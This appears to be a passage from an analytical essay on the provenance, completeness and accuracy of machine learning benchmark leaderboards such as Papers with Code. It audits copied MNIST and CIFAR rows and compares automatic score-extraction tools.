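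Dates changed as well. The FLSCNN row's date improved from 31 May 2015 in EFF's table to 16 March 2015 in the copies, which matches the month of the preprint. But both copies date *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* to March 2016, although Benenson and EFF both listed it under 2013.

Half of EFF's rows are missing from the copies. These are all 20 results from 2002 to 2011 and five later ones. EFF's table shows the MNIST record falling in three steps from 0.56% in 2002 to 0.35% in 2010, before the committee of 35 networks lowered it to 0.23%. The MNIST history in both copies starts with that committee, in February 2012. The DropConnect row, at 0.21%, was copied, but Papers With Code 2 has no paper or date for it and doesn't mark it as a record, even though it held first place for years.

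### Copying and confirmation

For rows inherited in this way, finding the same score on Benenson's pages, in the EFF notebook and on Papers with Code gave a reader in 2020 little extra reason to trust it. Somebody had sent Benenson the number, he had checked it against the paper once, and the other two tables mostly repeat his entry.

Suppose a person copying scores from papers gets one row in 20 wrong. If two people work independently, both will be wrong about the same row only once in 400 rows, and they will seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence that a score was copied correctly. If the second person copies the first person's table instead, the two tables agree on every row, including the one in 20 that is wrong.

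Papers With Code 2 and OpenCodePapers agree on FLSCNN, but both seem to descend from the same archive, so their agreement shows little more than that neither site garbled the row. The stronger evidence for the copying chain is the invented name, the changed MIM score and the full titles in the name column, because independent readers would be unlikely to produce these by chance.

The FLSCNN paper's abstract confirms that the original reading was right. Copying sometimes improved the tables, since EFF removed an odd row and recovered a lost one. But readers had to open the paper to know which changes were corrections.

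Results for other benchmarks probably have a history similar to MNIST's. Eckersley and Nasser list other collections merged into the EFF notebook, including Synnaeve's *WER are We* for speech recognition, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and the Swedish Computer Chess Association's ratings. Any of these results that Atlas ML took from EFF had also appeared in at least two tables before they reached Papers with Code.

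### Sotabench

In October 2019 Atlas ML tried to avoid copying scores altogether with a new service, Sotabench, which ran the authors' code and computed the scores itself. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, a researcher added a small Python file to the code repository, specifying how to run the model on given test data, and then submitted the repository. Sotabench ran the model on the standard test data, and again after every change to the main version of the code. It then compared the result with the score the authors had claimed, allowing a margin of error that depended on the benchmark.

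This resembled the SQuAD organisers' approach, but it covered benchmarks that had no organiser. It would have exposed a mistyped or rounded score immediately. It also reduced the uncertainty about protocol, because anyone could read the code that produced the score.

Wan (2019) reports in *Sotabench* that reactions were mostly positive, but that some people worried about cheating and one suggested a system for reporting and reviewing suspicious entries. Wan thought cheating on such a public platform would be easy to spot. That is true of tricks in the code that runs the test, but less clear for a model trained on the test images, which would simply score well. Such training is possible on a benchmark like MNIST because its labels are public.

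Sotabench also depended on authors publishing working code, and many had not. In the copies of the MNIST table, 10 of the 25 rows inherited from EFF, including FLSCNN, have no link to any code. Sotabench could not have tested those, and a link in the other 15 does not guarantee that the trained network is still available. For results from before 2016, somebody would often have had to rebuild the system from the paper's description.

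It is unclear how long Sotabench ran, but it did not replace the copied tables. The MNIST leaderboard kept listing scores from papers, and the newest one in Papers With Code 2 is from 31 October 2024.

### Sale, closure and what survives

Facebook, now Meta, bought Atlas ML in 2019, 18 months after the startup's launch, according to Entrepreneur First. Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, on the 24th or 25th according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* from CodeSOTA, a would-be replacement. The old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, which hosts machine learning models and data.

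The data remained available after the site closed because Papers with Code had offered daily copies for download under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds about 576,000 paper records, 300,000 links between papers and code, 15,000 dataset records and 8,730 method records. It also has about 2,250 entries for the evaluation tables, probably one for each top-level task, since sota-extractor's format nests datasets and rows inside tasks. Coursera describes the archive as a community-maintained mirror of a snapshot that is also available elsewhere, and notes that nothing has been added to either since July 2025.

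A snapshot preserves the final state of a table but not the edits that produced it. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* lists the historical benchmark tables among the information that is "not fully recoverable". The live site had kept a version of every page, which could have shown when the FLSCNN row was added and who changed 0.37 to 0.4. NLP-progress still allows that sort of check because its full history is on GitHub.

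Hugging Face has said it will continue the work of Papers with Code, but its leaderboards accept only models that are publicly available on its platform and run with its evaluation tools. They are closer to Sotabench than to the old tables, and they leave out almost everything from before 2016. In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee launched a separate revival at paperswithcode.co. A week later, Niels Rogge (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, counted about 3,000 evaluations on it. He was gradually adding more, starting with the models in Hugging Face's software library, and AI was filling in tasks, code links and scores for newly submitted papers.

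## Completeness: the share of results that the tables caught

Copying rows from one table to another spread them more widely, but it could not supply scores that nobody had collected. Completeness is a fraction:

completeness = results in the table ÷ results that belong in the table

Completeness is the number of results in a table divided by the number that belong there. Anyone can count the first, but the second is harder to determine because nobody has a full list of published scores, and which scores belong depends on what a reader wants from the table.

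### Four ways to count what belongs

| What belongs | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|
| every benchmark | finding out whether anyone has tested systems on a task |
| every paper that reports a score on one benchmark | seeing which methods people have tried and how a typical one does |
| every result that set a record | knowing the best score now or at an earlier date |
| every year since the dataset appeared | following progress from the start |

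Papers with Code was strongest in the number of benchmarks it covered. By June 2023 it had 11,470 leaderboards, according to *LEGOBench*, which counts each combination of dataset, task and metric as a separate leaderboard. They held 70,559 entries, an average of about six each. The largest, for ImageNet, had 863.

Most of the tables were too short to show much history. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 of the site's benchmarks in computer vision and language. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. To compare the shapes of record curves, the researchers required at least five entries spread over at least a year, and 654 benchmarks qualified.

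A six-row table may be nearly complete for a benchmark that few people used, but it would hold a tiny fraction of the results for a popular one. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found 4,384 datasets on Papers with Code in June 2021, and 3,760 of them had fewer than five papers each by a conservative count.

The ImageNet table that Eckersley and Nasser kept has only nine rows, but it covers every yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. It shows how fast the contest scores improved but leaves out almost all the methods that people tried on ImageNet.

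Their MNIST table is much longer but misses some years. LeCun and colleagues published MNIST scores in 1998, but the table starts in 2002 and has nothing from 2004 or 2005. The CIFAR-10 dataset dates from 2009, and the first row in its table is from July 2011.

Organisers who score every system themselves, as SQuAD's do, can list every test result. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, a volunteer had to find each paper before its results could be listed.

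### An audit of record results

Ott and colleagues also measured how many record-setting results Papers with Code had caught. They picked ten language and ten vision datasets at random from the site. They then used Google Scholar to find the papers that introduced these datasets and all the papers that cited them, 7,595 in total.

Reading all of these would have taken too long, so the researchers drew a random sample of 365 citing papers. They checked whether each paper reported a score on the benchmark, whether that score was the best at the time, and whether Papers with Code listed it. Most cited a dataset without reporting any score on it. Only 14 of the 365, or 3.84%, reported a new record.

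Ott and colleagues then scaled this share up to the whole collection:

0.0384 × 7,595 ≈ 291 papers with a record result

Papers with Code had record results from 95 of the 291 record-setting papers, or about 33%. On average, each dataset had nearly 15 record-setting papers, and the site covered fewer than five of them.

### How uncertain the one-third is

The estimate depends on only 14 record-setting papers. If the sample had happened to include 10, the same calculation would have given a coverage of 46%, and if it had included 18, the coverage would have been 25%.

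The researchers chose a sample of 365 to get a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin applies to a share near one half. Here the share was under 4%, which is smaller than the margin.

A better guide is the 95% Wilson interval for 14 out of 365, which runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%. The Wilson method is standard and works well for small shares. Each end of the interval gives a different number of record-setting papers and a different coverage.

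| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citing papers with a record | 2.3% | 3.84% | 6.3% |
| Record-setting papers among the 7,595 | 175 | 291 | 481 |
| Coverage, with 95 papers listed | 54% | 33% | 20% |

Papers with Code may have had between a fifth and just over half of the record results on these datasets.

Coverage may be lower than one-third, given how Ott and colleagues describe their checks. They looked for results that were records at the time and were "not currently covered by Papers With Code". If all 14 papers were missing from the site, then 291 estimates only the missing records, and the 95 listed ones must be added. The total would be 386 and the coverage about 25%, with an interval from 16% to 35%. Ott and colleagues treat 291 as the total, so one-third is the figure to quote, but if their description is exact, the true coverage is more likely to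 be below one-third than above it.

The interval also doesn't account for the uncertainty from sampling only 20 datasets, since another 20 might have had better or worse tables. Because all 20 came from Papers with Code, the audit can't show how many benchmarks had no table there.

The audit also doesn't show how complete the leaderboards were when they opened in February 2019, because Ott and colleagues used data exported on 30 July 2022, almost three and a half years later. In that time volunteers could add missing old results, but researchers also published many new ones. Coverage in 2019 could therefore have been higher or lower than a third.

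### Papers on the site and scores in the tables

Koch and colleagues judged Papers with Code more favourably, using a much larger sample. They wanted to know whether the site represented machine learning research well enough for their study of datasets. They took all 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 in Microsoft Academic, an index of scholarly papers, and searched for each one on Papers with Code.

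The site had 58.9% of the 46,774 papers, and these had received 89.3% of all the citations. On average, a paper on the site had nearly six times as many citations as a missing one. Coverage rose from 38.9% of the papers from 2015 to 68.8% of those from 2020, but the papers on the site received at least 86% of the citations in every year.

This seems to conflict with a coverage of one-third because the two studies counted different things. Koch and colleagues counted a paper as covered if it was on the site at all. Papers with Code collected papers largely by software, and a paper could have its own page, with an abstract and a link to code, without any of its scores appearing in a leaderboard. A person usually had to add the scores to a table. Koch and colleagues note that their check doesn't show whether the information about each included paper was complete.

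Other counts from the same summer show how few papers were in a table. Koch and colleagues report that the site had 137,510 papers with abstracts in June 2021 and linked 60,647 papers to at least one dataset. That August, Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues imported the site's benchmark results, which came from 7,649 papers, for *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (2021). That is about one in 18 of all the papers and one in eight of those linked to a dataset.

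Many of the other papers had no score to list. Theoretical papers have none, and the site linked a paper to a dataset if the dataset's name appeared in it several times, even if the paper reported no test on that dataset. Still, the gap between 60,647 and 7,649 is large enough that the tables could have missed many scores.

The two findings fit together as a product:

share of records in a table = share of record-setting papers on the site × share of those whose record is in a table

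If Papers with Code had 58.9% of the record-setting papers, the same share as for conference papers in general, then a coverage of one-third means that about 55% of the record-setting papers on the site had their record in a table. Record-setting papers probably attract more citations than most, so the site may have had closer to 89.3% of them, in which case only about 37% of those had their record in a table. Either way, a paper could be on the site without its best score being in a table.

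Koch and colleagues looked only at ten leading conferences, while Ott and colleagues included anything on Google Scholar that cited one of the datasets. Some of the records Ott and colleagues found may come from less prominent venues, which Papers with Code probably covered less well.

### Missing records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-10 table that Eckersley and Nasser kept until July 2017 lacks three prominent methods from 2016 and 2017. Its best row is fractional max-pooling, at 3.47% error.

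The earliest is Wide ResNet, from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). It is a variant of the residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Other researchers had made these networks deeper, up to about a thousand layers, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis made them shallower and wider. Their best error on CIFAR-10 was 3.8%, from a single training run. A smaller version had a median error of 4.00% over five runs.

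"Wide Residual Networks" described its results as the best published without ensembling. Its 3.8% error on CIFAR-10 was worse than an earlier 3.47%, so it did not set an outright record there. Its absence makes the table less complete as a list of papers but does not affect the list of records.

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. DenseNet's best error was 3.46%, or 346 mistakes on 10,000 test images. This set a record by one image, since fractional max-pooling had made 347 mistakes. The paper compared DenseNet with nine earlier methods, but not with fractional max-pooling. A later version, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), still compares the 3.46% with Wide ResNet.

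The clearest omission is Shake-Shake, a training method from *Shake-Shake regularization* (Gastaldi, 2017). During training, it mixes the outputs of two parallel branches in each block of the network in random proportions, so the network can't rely too heavily on either branch. Gastaldi reported an average error of 2.86% over five training runs. Even the worst run, at 2.95%, was well below 3.46%. The best run had an error of 2.72%, the same figure as the 2017 paper on Thoma's page, so Thoma was probably listing Shake-Shake.

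Eckersley and Nasser also kept a table for CIFAR-100, where the best result is an error of 22.71% from a residual network with 1,001 layers. All three missing methods had much lower errors, as did ResNeXt, another residual network, which Gastaldi includes in his comparison.

| Missing method | CIFAR-10 error | Below the table's best of 3.47%? | CIFAR-100 error | Below the table's best of 22.71%? |
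|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 3.8% | no | 18.3% | yes |
| ResNeXt | 3.58% | no | 17.31% | yes |
| DenseNet | 3.46% | by one image | 17.18% | yes |
| Shake-Shake | 2.86% | yes | 15.85% | yes |

The figures for Wide ResNet probably come from a revised version of the paper. Zagoruyko and Komodakis first posted it in May 2016, but the version with 3.8% mentions their entry in a 2016 object detection challenge. Huang and colleagues list Wide ResNet at 4.17% on CIFAR-10 and 20.50% on CIFAR-100, apparently from an earlier version. Using these older figures would not change the answers in the table.

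The record in Eckersley and Nasser's CIFAR-10 table was nearly right for more than two years and became clearly wrong only when Gastaldi published. The record in their CIFAR-100 table was wrong from 2016, and by July 2017 it was almost seven percentage points behind. A trend read from the CIFAR-100 table would therefore be much more misleading.

The CIFAR-10 table has nine records and lacks at least two, so it is at most 82% complete. The CIFAR-100 table also has nine but lacks at least three, so it is at most 75% complete.

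The three papers also allow a rough check of how complete the CIFAR-10 table is. Their comparison tables and their own methods cover 14 approaches to CIFAR-10. Eckersley and Nasser include six of the seven that date from 2015 or earlier, missing only FitNet, but just one of the seven from 2016 or 2017, the residual network with 1,001 layers. Fourteen methods from three papers are not a random sample, but the drop is probably too sharp to be chance. It coincides with the end of Benenson's updates in early 2016.

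People kept adding rows to the CIFAR-10 table, and eight have dates after January 2016. The best of the eight, with an error rate of 3.65%, comes from a program that designs neural networks automatically. None of them set a record, so whoever added them was evidently not choosing papers by score alone.

### Delay between publication and listing

Some results are missing from a table only because nobody has noticed, checked and added them yet. Singh and colleagues call this a "natural latency".

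Finding the papers may well be the hardest step in keeping a table complete. Singh and colleagues took a list of 166 state-of-the-art papers on 27 deep learning topics, compiled by people who knew the field, and searched for each topic on Google Scholar. Only 12 of the papers appeared in the first 20 results. Semantic Scholar returned 11. A volunteer who relied on searches like these would have missed most of the papers worth adding.

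Singh and colleagues did not measure how long the delay lasts, and no single figure could describe every table. On NLP-progress, proposed changes in the incomplete sample mentioned earlier took an average of 74 days to close, not counting the time before somebody noticed the paper and entered the score.

Because the number of papers was growing quickly, even a modest delay could leave a table noticeably incomplete. Blagec and colleagues cite a count showing that AI papers on arXiv increased more than sixfold between 2015 and 2020. Suppose that benchmark results grew sixfold in five years as well, and that every result eventually reached its table, but *L* years late. The table would then contain all the results that existed *L* years ago, and its completeness today would be

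completeness = 6^(−*L*/5)

This gives 84% for a delay of six months and 70% for a delay of a year. The missing results would always be the newest ones.

Delays in adding results are worse for someone who only wants the current record. In Eckersley and Nasser's CIFAR-10 table, the nine records came about five and a half months apart on average. If each had taken three months to reach the table, the top row would have been out of date close to half the time.

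Delay can explain only some of the missing CIFAR methods. Shake-Shake was about two months old when Eckersley and Nasser recorded their last result in July 2017, so perhaps nobody had added it yet. Wide ResNet had been public for 14 months by then and DenseNet for 11, and the table already included several newer papers, so these two look like real omissions. After the project stopped, results still waiting to be added were left out permanently too.

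Koch and colleagues found only 38.9% of 2015's conference papers on Papers with Code. Delay can't explain this either, because those papers had been out for more than five years when they checked. The site opened in 2018, and its staff and volunteers mostly added new papers as they came out. They also added some older papers, but many never got a page.

### Which years the tables cover

The benchmark data that Blagec and colleagues took from Papers with Code has 26,495 results on 3,633 datasets, an average of about seven per dataset, from papers dated 2000 to August 2021.

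The results are spread very unevenly over those years. Blagec and colleagues plot the number of papers per year on a logarithmic scale, which makes the early years look fuller than they are.

Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks on the same site began to rise in 2013 and that their use peaked in 2020, when 432 language benchmarks and 1,100 vision benchmarks received at least one new result. Koch and colleagues started their analysis with papers from 2015 because the site had so few earlier ones. Although the collection's papers date from 2000 to 2021, most benchmarks therefore have no results from the first half of that period.

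Researchers had published scores that are missing from the early years of the tables. Eckersley and Nasser, for example, had already collected and dated the 20 early MNIST results that were lost in the transfer to Papers with Code.

The most recent year in any copy of the data is also incomplete, because results are listed late. This affected how Ott and colleagues sorted benchmarks into active and abandoned ones. They called a benchmark "disbanded" if it had no further results from a given year onwards, and the largest number fell into this group in 2021. They attribute part of that peak to the date when they took their copy, since new results for some of these benchmarks may not have been listed yet.

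## Accuracy: whether a row repeats its paper correctly

A score in a table is only useful if somebody copied it correctly. A row is accurate if it agrees with its paper in every field, and the accuracy of a whole table is the share of its rows that do:

accuracy of a table = rows that agree with their papers ÷ rows checked

Accuracy here means whether a row repeats its paper correctly, not a model's score on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10. It is easier to measure than completeness, because a checker needs only the row and the paper, not a list of everything published. A row can misreport its paper in six ways.

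| Field | Example of a mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number | a contributor copies the score of a rival method | the method looks better or worse than it is |
| Dataset | the score comes from a harder version of the dataset | the row sits among results on a different test |
| Metric | a score that allows five guesses per image appears among scores that allow one | the method looks much better than it is |
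| Direction | a program treats an error rate as a score where higher is better | the worst result becomes the record |
| Paper | the row names a paper that only reprinted the score | the wrong researchers get the credit |
| Date | the row has the wrong conference year | the record curve steps down at the wrong time |

### The MNIST row with 14.53% error

The oddest row in *Classification datasets results* is the last one in the MNIST table, which gives an error of 14.53%. Even a simple linear classifier did better in the 1990s, with an error of 12.0%.

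The row's source is Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015), *Deep Representation Learning with Target Coding*. Researchers usually train a classifier to output one number per class, with a one for the right class and zeros for the others. Yang and colleagues replaced this with a longer code of ones and zeros for each class, and the codes for any two classes differ in half their positions. Their results table has a column headed "MNIST", but according to a footnote, the dataset is a variant called mnist-rot-back-image, which has rotated digits on irrelevant backgrounds. Their best network had an accuracy of 85.47% on it, or an error of 14.53%.

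The contributor therefore found the right paper, copied the number correctly and subtracted correctly, but named the wrong dataset. An error of 14.53% was good for the rotated digits, because the same network with the usual output code had an error of 20.75%. Benenson could easily have missed the mistake when he checked the row, because the paper's introduction also calls the dataset just MNIST. Eckersley and Nasser were right to leave the row out of their own table.

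The row with the 14.53% error doesn't affect the MNIST record, which depends only on the lowest errors, but it distorts calculations that use all the rows, such as averages. The average error of the 17 MNIST rows from 2015 is 1.34% with it and 0.51% without it. A program that treated higher error as better would pick this row as the state of the art.

### Two wrong years and a paper listed twice

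Two papers have different years in different tables on Benenson's page. Both appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference held each spring.

| Paper | Venue in the CIFAR-10 table | Venue in the CIFAR-100 table |
|---|---|---|
| *Striving for Simplicity* | ICLR 2015 | ICLR 2014 |
| *All you need is a good init* | ICLR 2016 | ICLR 2015 |

The preprint dates show that the CIFAR-100 table gives the wrong venue for both papers. *Striving for Simplicity* came out in December 2014, months after ICLR 2014, and *All you need is a good init* came out in autumn 2015, after ICLR 2015. Contributors typed the venue separately for each row, so two rows for the same paper could list different venues.

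A one-year error in the venue column can add a false step to a curve of record accuracies. The row for *Striving for Simplicity*, with 66.29% accuracy on CIFAR-100, lists ICLR 2014, which is one year too early. That date would make the result a record, ahead of the best earlier row, Network in Network at 64.32%. But another preprint had already reported 75.7% by December 2014, so *Striving for Simplicity* never held first place.

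The STL-10 table lists *Deep Learning of Invariant Features via Simulated Fixations in Video* twice, at 61% and 56.5%. The first result used extra training video and the second did not. Yang and colleagues also list the method at 61%. Both rows can be accurate, but the table should show that they come from different protocols.

### Ten rows compared with their papers

Rows that look odd are bound to include mistakes, so a fairer test needs rows that look normal. Ten such rows come from four papers. Two are the CIFAR-100 and STL-10 results of Yang and colleagues. Three are from Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), *BinaryConnect*, which trains networks whose connections can only be +1 or −1. Four are from Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), *Maxout Networks*, which introduced a unit that outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The last is from *Batch-normalized Maxout Network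 in Network* (2015), which builds on the maxout unit.

| Paper | Dataset | Benenson's row | Figure in the paper | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryConnect | MNIST | 1.01% error | 1.18% error | no |
| BinaryConnect | CIFAR-10 | 91.73% accuracy | 8.27% error | yes |
| BinaryConnect | SVHN | 2.15% error | 2.15% error | yes |
| Maxout Networks | MNIST | 0.45% error | 0.45% error | yes |
| Maxout Networks | CIFAR-10 | 90.65% accuracy | 9.35% or 9.38% error | unclear |
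| Maxout Networks | CIFAR-100 | 61.43% accuracy | 38.57% error | yes |
| Maxout Networks | SVHN | 2.47% error | 2.47% error | yes |
| Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network | SVHN | 1.81% error | 1.81% error | yes |
| Target Coding | CIFAR-100 | 64.77% accuracy | 64.77% accuracy | yes |
| Target Coding | STL-10 | 73.15% accuracy | 73.15% accuracy | yes |

Eight rows agree with their papers, one is wrong and one is unclear. The wrong row lists BinaryConnect's error on MNIST as 1.01%, which belongs to an ordinary network with dropout that Courbariaux and colleagues trained for comparison. Their best two-valued network had an average error of 1.18% over six runs. The contributor apparently took the lowest figure that had no citation beside it. The mistake moves BinaryConnect up only two places in the table, but it reverses the paper's finding that the method worked slightly less well than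 dropout on this test. Eckersley and Nasser copied the 1.01% unchanged.

The unclear row results from an inconsistency in the paper itself. Goodfellow and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 error as 9.35% in the text and 9.38% in the results table, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Benenson's accuracy of 90.65% matches the text, while *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* quotes the 9.38% error, so the two disagree even though each copied a published figure correctly.

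One of the ten rows is wrong, an error rate of 10% with a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 40%. The sample isn't random. All ten rows come from four papers, and one person may have entered every row from a paper, so the rows are not independent. The four papers date from 2013 to 2015, so the sample leaves out older rows. It also excludes the 14.53% row, which was checked because its value looked strange.

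Comparison tables in three of these papers quote scores for 17 more rows on Benenson's page. Goodfellow and colleagues quote eight, Yang and colleagues six and Courbariaux and colleagues three. Sixteen of the 17 scores match the page. This is weaker evidence than opening the original papers, because a contributor could have taken a score from a comparison table.

The exception is a 2011 result on STL-10 by Coates and Ng. Benenson lists it as 60.1% with a margin of one percentage point, and Yang and colleagues list it as 60.01%. Benenson's figure is probably right, since the margin suggests that the contributor had the original paper open, and 60.1 is easy to mistype as 60.01. If so, researchers also make copying mistakes in published tables.

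### When the paper is wrong

A row can match its paper and still be misleading, because papers contain mistakes too. According to a footnote in *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units* (2013), Goodfellow and colleagues prepared the CIFAR-100 images differently from how their paper described. Benenson's row for that result correctly repeats the published score, 61.43%, so it counts as accurate, and comparing it with the paper could not have revealed the problem.

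The paper with that footnote also misstates the size of the SVHN test set as 20,032 images, while Goodfellow and colleagues give 26,032. Anyone converting an error rate into a number of misread images would get a different answer depending on which paper they used.

### Metric names and directions on Papers with Code

Benenson fixed a single metric for each table, but contributors to Papers with Code could type metric names themselves. The resulting inconsistencies became clear when other researchers tried to use all the tables at once.

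Blagec and colleagues found more than 800 different metric names in the data they imported in August 2021. Some metrics appeared under more than 60 names. Two machine learning experts spent several months tidying the tasks and metrics. They chose one standard name for each metric, preferring the title of its Wikipedia article where that made sense, and assigned the other names to it.

A second spelling doesn't make any single score wrong, but it can split a ranking. If one person enters a result under "F1" and another enters theirs under "F-score", a program sees two metrics, each with its own record. Both records may be lower than the real one or date from the wrong year. (F1 is a standard score that combines how many of a system's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.)

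The same thing happened on NLP-progress, even though a reviewer saw each change. Hou, Jochim and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores*, downloaded its tables together with 332 of the papers and had to clean the data by hand. They merged "F1", "F-score" and "Fscore", and split up tables that had a column for each dataset where the metrics should have been. A program would record the dataset's name in such a table as a metric, although a person would understand the layout.

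Mistakes about direction, meaning whether a higher or lower value is better, are more serious. Ott and colleagues needed to know the direction of every metric to draw record curves automatically. In the Papers with Code data, contributors had used 662 metrics consistently and 87 in conflicting ways, with higher counted as better on one benchmark and lower on another. Ott and colleagues attributed the conflicts to poor data quality and resolved them by hand.

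The 87 metrics are about 12% of the total, but the share of rows with the wrong direction could be far lower, or higher if a popular benchmark had the wrong label. One badly labelled benchmark is enough to put a metric among the 87, even if contributors used it correctly on hundreds of others. Common metrics are also more likely to have a conflict because people used them more often.

Both counts come from data from 2021 or later. The site was much smaller when its leaderboards opened, so fewer names could clash, but it already combined rows from several collections, each with its own conventions.

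### A hand-made set of tables

The most direct way to find errors in a table is to rebuild it from the papers. Şahinuç and colleagues did this in *Efficient Performance Tracking* for a set of results they named SciLead. They picked language tasks from NLP-progress that had many papers, downloaded 43 of the papers, and recorded every combination of task, dataset and metric each reported, with the best score of the paper's own method. They then standardized the names of tasks, datasets and metrics across papers and kept only the tables with at least three papers.

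This produced 27 tables with an average of about five papers each. Before that last step, they had found 138 combinations of task, dataset and metric in the 43 papers, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. Keeping tables with two papers would have left 62 tables.

To show why the work was needed, they examined the Papers with Code entry for one 2018 paper by Xin, Hart and colleagues on labelling words in sentences. The paper has six main results.

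| Task | Dataset | Score | On Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | CoNLL-2003, English | 91.64 | no fault mentioned |
| Finding names in text | CoNLL-2003, German | 79.43 | missing |
| Finding names in text | CoNLL-2002, Spanish | 86.68 | missing |
| Finding names in text | CoNLL-2002, Dutch | 87.81 | missing |
| Splitting sentences into phrases | CoNLL-2000 | 95.29 | wrong dataset, Penn Treebank |
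| Labelling nouns, verbs and so on | Penn Treebank | 97.58 | no fault mentioned |

Three results were missing, which is a failure of completeness, and a fourth was listed under the Penn Treebank instead of CoNLL-2000. The mistake is understandable, because CoNLL-2000's sentences come from the Penn Treebank. But a reader who looked up the best result for CoNLL-2000 would not have found this paper, and the Penn Treebank table would have had a score that didn't belong there.

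Even the corrected version may contain an error. SciLead's worked example gives the metric for the last row as F1, while its other examples for the same task and dataset use accuracy. If the F1 label had gone into the final tables, the result would have been in a separate table from the competing results.

Şahinuç and colleagues also make the broader claim that such faults are widespread in community-made tables. This is plausible, and the audit by Ott and colleagues supports the part about missing results. But Şahinuç and colleagues report only part of the analysis behind their claim. They work through one paper and don't say how many tables they examined or what share of the rows was wrong. Their example shows that a serious mistake could get onto Papers with Code, but not how often this happened.

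### Why software could not check the tables

A program that read papers reliably could have checked every row in an afternoon. Researchers built two such programs around 2020, but neither was good enough. Their results use the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's rows that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct rows that the program finds. A perfect program has an F1 of 100%.

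Hou and colleagues built TDMS-IE, which extracts the task, dataset, metric and score from a paper's PDF. One model compares the title, abstract, table captions and descriptions of experiments with a list of 77 known combinations of task, dataset and metric, and decides which ones the paper covers. Another model picks the score from the numbers in bold, because authors often print the best score that way, by choosing the number whose caption and column headings fit best.

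TDMS-IE found the right combination with an F1 of 66%, but its F1 fell to 11.8% when it also had to find the score. This was partly because it had trouble reading tables from PDF files. In a test on 50 tables, its F1 was only 43% for extracting a number correctly along with its bold type, caption, and row and column labels. Another cause was its reliance on bold type. In ten papers that Hou and colleagues checked by hand, five of the 23 correct scores were not in bold, and some authors bolded a rival's best score instead. The program then credited the rival's score to the paper, much as a contributor did with BinaryConnect.

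They also tried TDMS-IE on 3,850 older papers and checked its top ten predictions for each of ten benchmarks. Only five of the 100 predictions had the right score. It often selected papers on the right task that used another year's dataset, a mistake volunteers also make.

*AxCell* (2020) is by Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, including Ruder and the founders of Papers with Code, Stojnic and Taylor. Their program reads a paper's LaTeX source code, so it doesn't have to guess where a table's columns begin and end. It first decides whether a table compares the new method with rivals. It then labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own method, a rival method or something else, and uses the surrounding text to match each number to a known leaderboard. Finally, it discards the rivals' scores and keeps the best of what remains.

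AxCell recovered complete rows with an F1 of 25.8% on the papers in Hou and colleagues' collection that had LaTeX source. TDMS-IE scored 7.5% on the same papers and 11.8% on the full test set. AxCell reached 28.7% on a larger set of results from Papers with Code.

Suppose a volunteer used AxCell to check a table of 100 rows, five of them wrong. AxCell's recall was about 24%, so it would confirm about 23 of the 95 correct rows. It would extract a different result or none for the other 72, and it would not confirm the five wrong rows either, so the volunteer would have to look up 77 rows to find five mistakes. With TDMS-IE, whose recall was about 8%, the volunteer would have to look up 92, which is hardly less work than checking all 100.

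The researchers scored the programs against the rows that volunteers had entered on NLP-progress and Papers with Code, treating those rows as correct. If a volunteer had copied a score wrongly and the program read it correctly, the program lost a point. The tests therefore measured how often the programs agreed with the volunteers, but could not show which was right when they disagreed.

AxCell was more useful for preventing mistakes. Kardas and colleagues call human annotation "laborious and error-prone", and they used AxCell to help annotators on Papers with Code. When a person selected a number in a paper, AxCell suggested the five most likely leaderboards and converted the value into the right form. In tests where people had already labelled the table cells, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85% of speech recognition results and 97% of image segmentation results. AxCell came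 out in 2020, too late to affect the first leaderboards.

### What newer systems can do

Language models have greatly improved automatic extraction. On SciLead, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, recovered complete rows with an F1 of 55.3% when given a list of possible tasks, datasets and metrics. AxCell scored 19.3% on the 36 papers with LaTeX source. In the 100-row example, GPT-4 Turbo's recall of about 55% would leave a volunteer with 48 rows to check instead of 77.

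The numbers remained the hardest part to extract. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 87% to 91% for tasks, datasets and metrics, but only 69% for the numbers. Şahinuç and colleagues examined 58 of its mistakes in the five papers where it did worst. In 19, the model had taken a number from the wrong table or missed the best result, for instance by confusing the final test with a trial run on other data. In 18, an appendix had caused the error, and in 21 the model had missed the result altogether.

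In 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented *LAG*, a system that searches for recent papers on a topic, reads their tables and builds a ranking without a list of known benchmarks. It also records the experimental settings behind each score, which the volunteer tables mostly lacked. A 20-row table took a person about 19 minutes and the system about two. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 70% and a recall of 68% for tables of this size, but these figures measure whether each row belongs to the topic, not whether its score is right, so they can't be compared with the 55% for GPT-4 Turbo.

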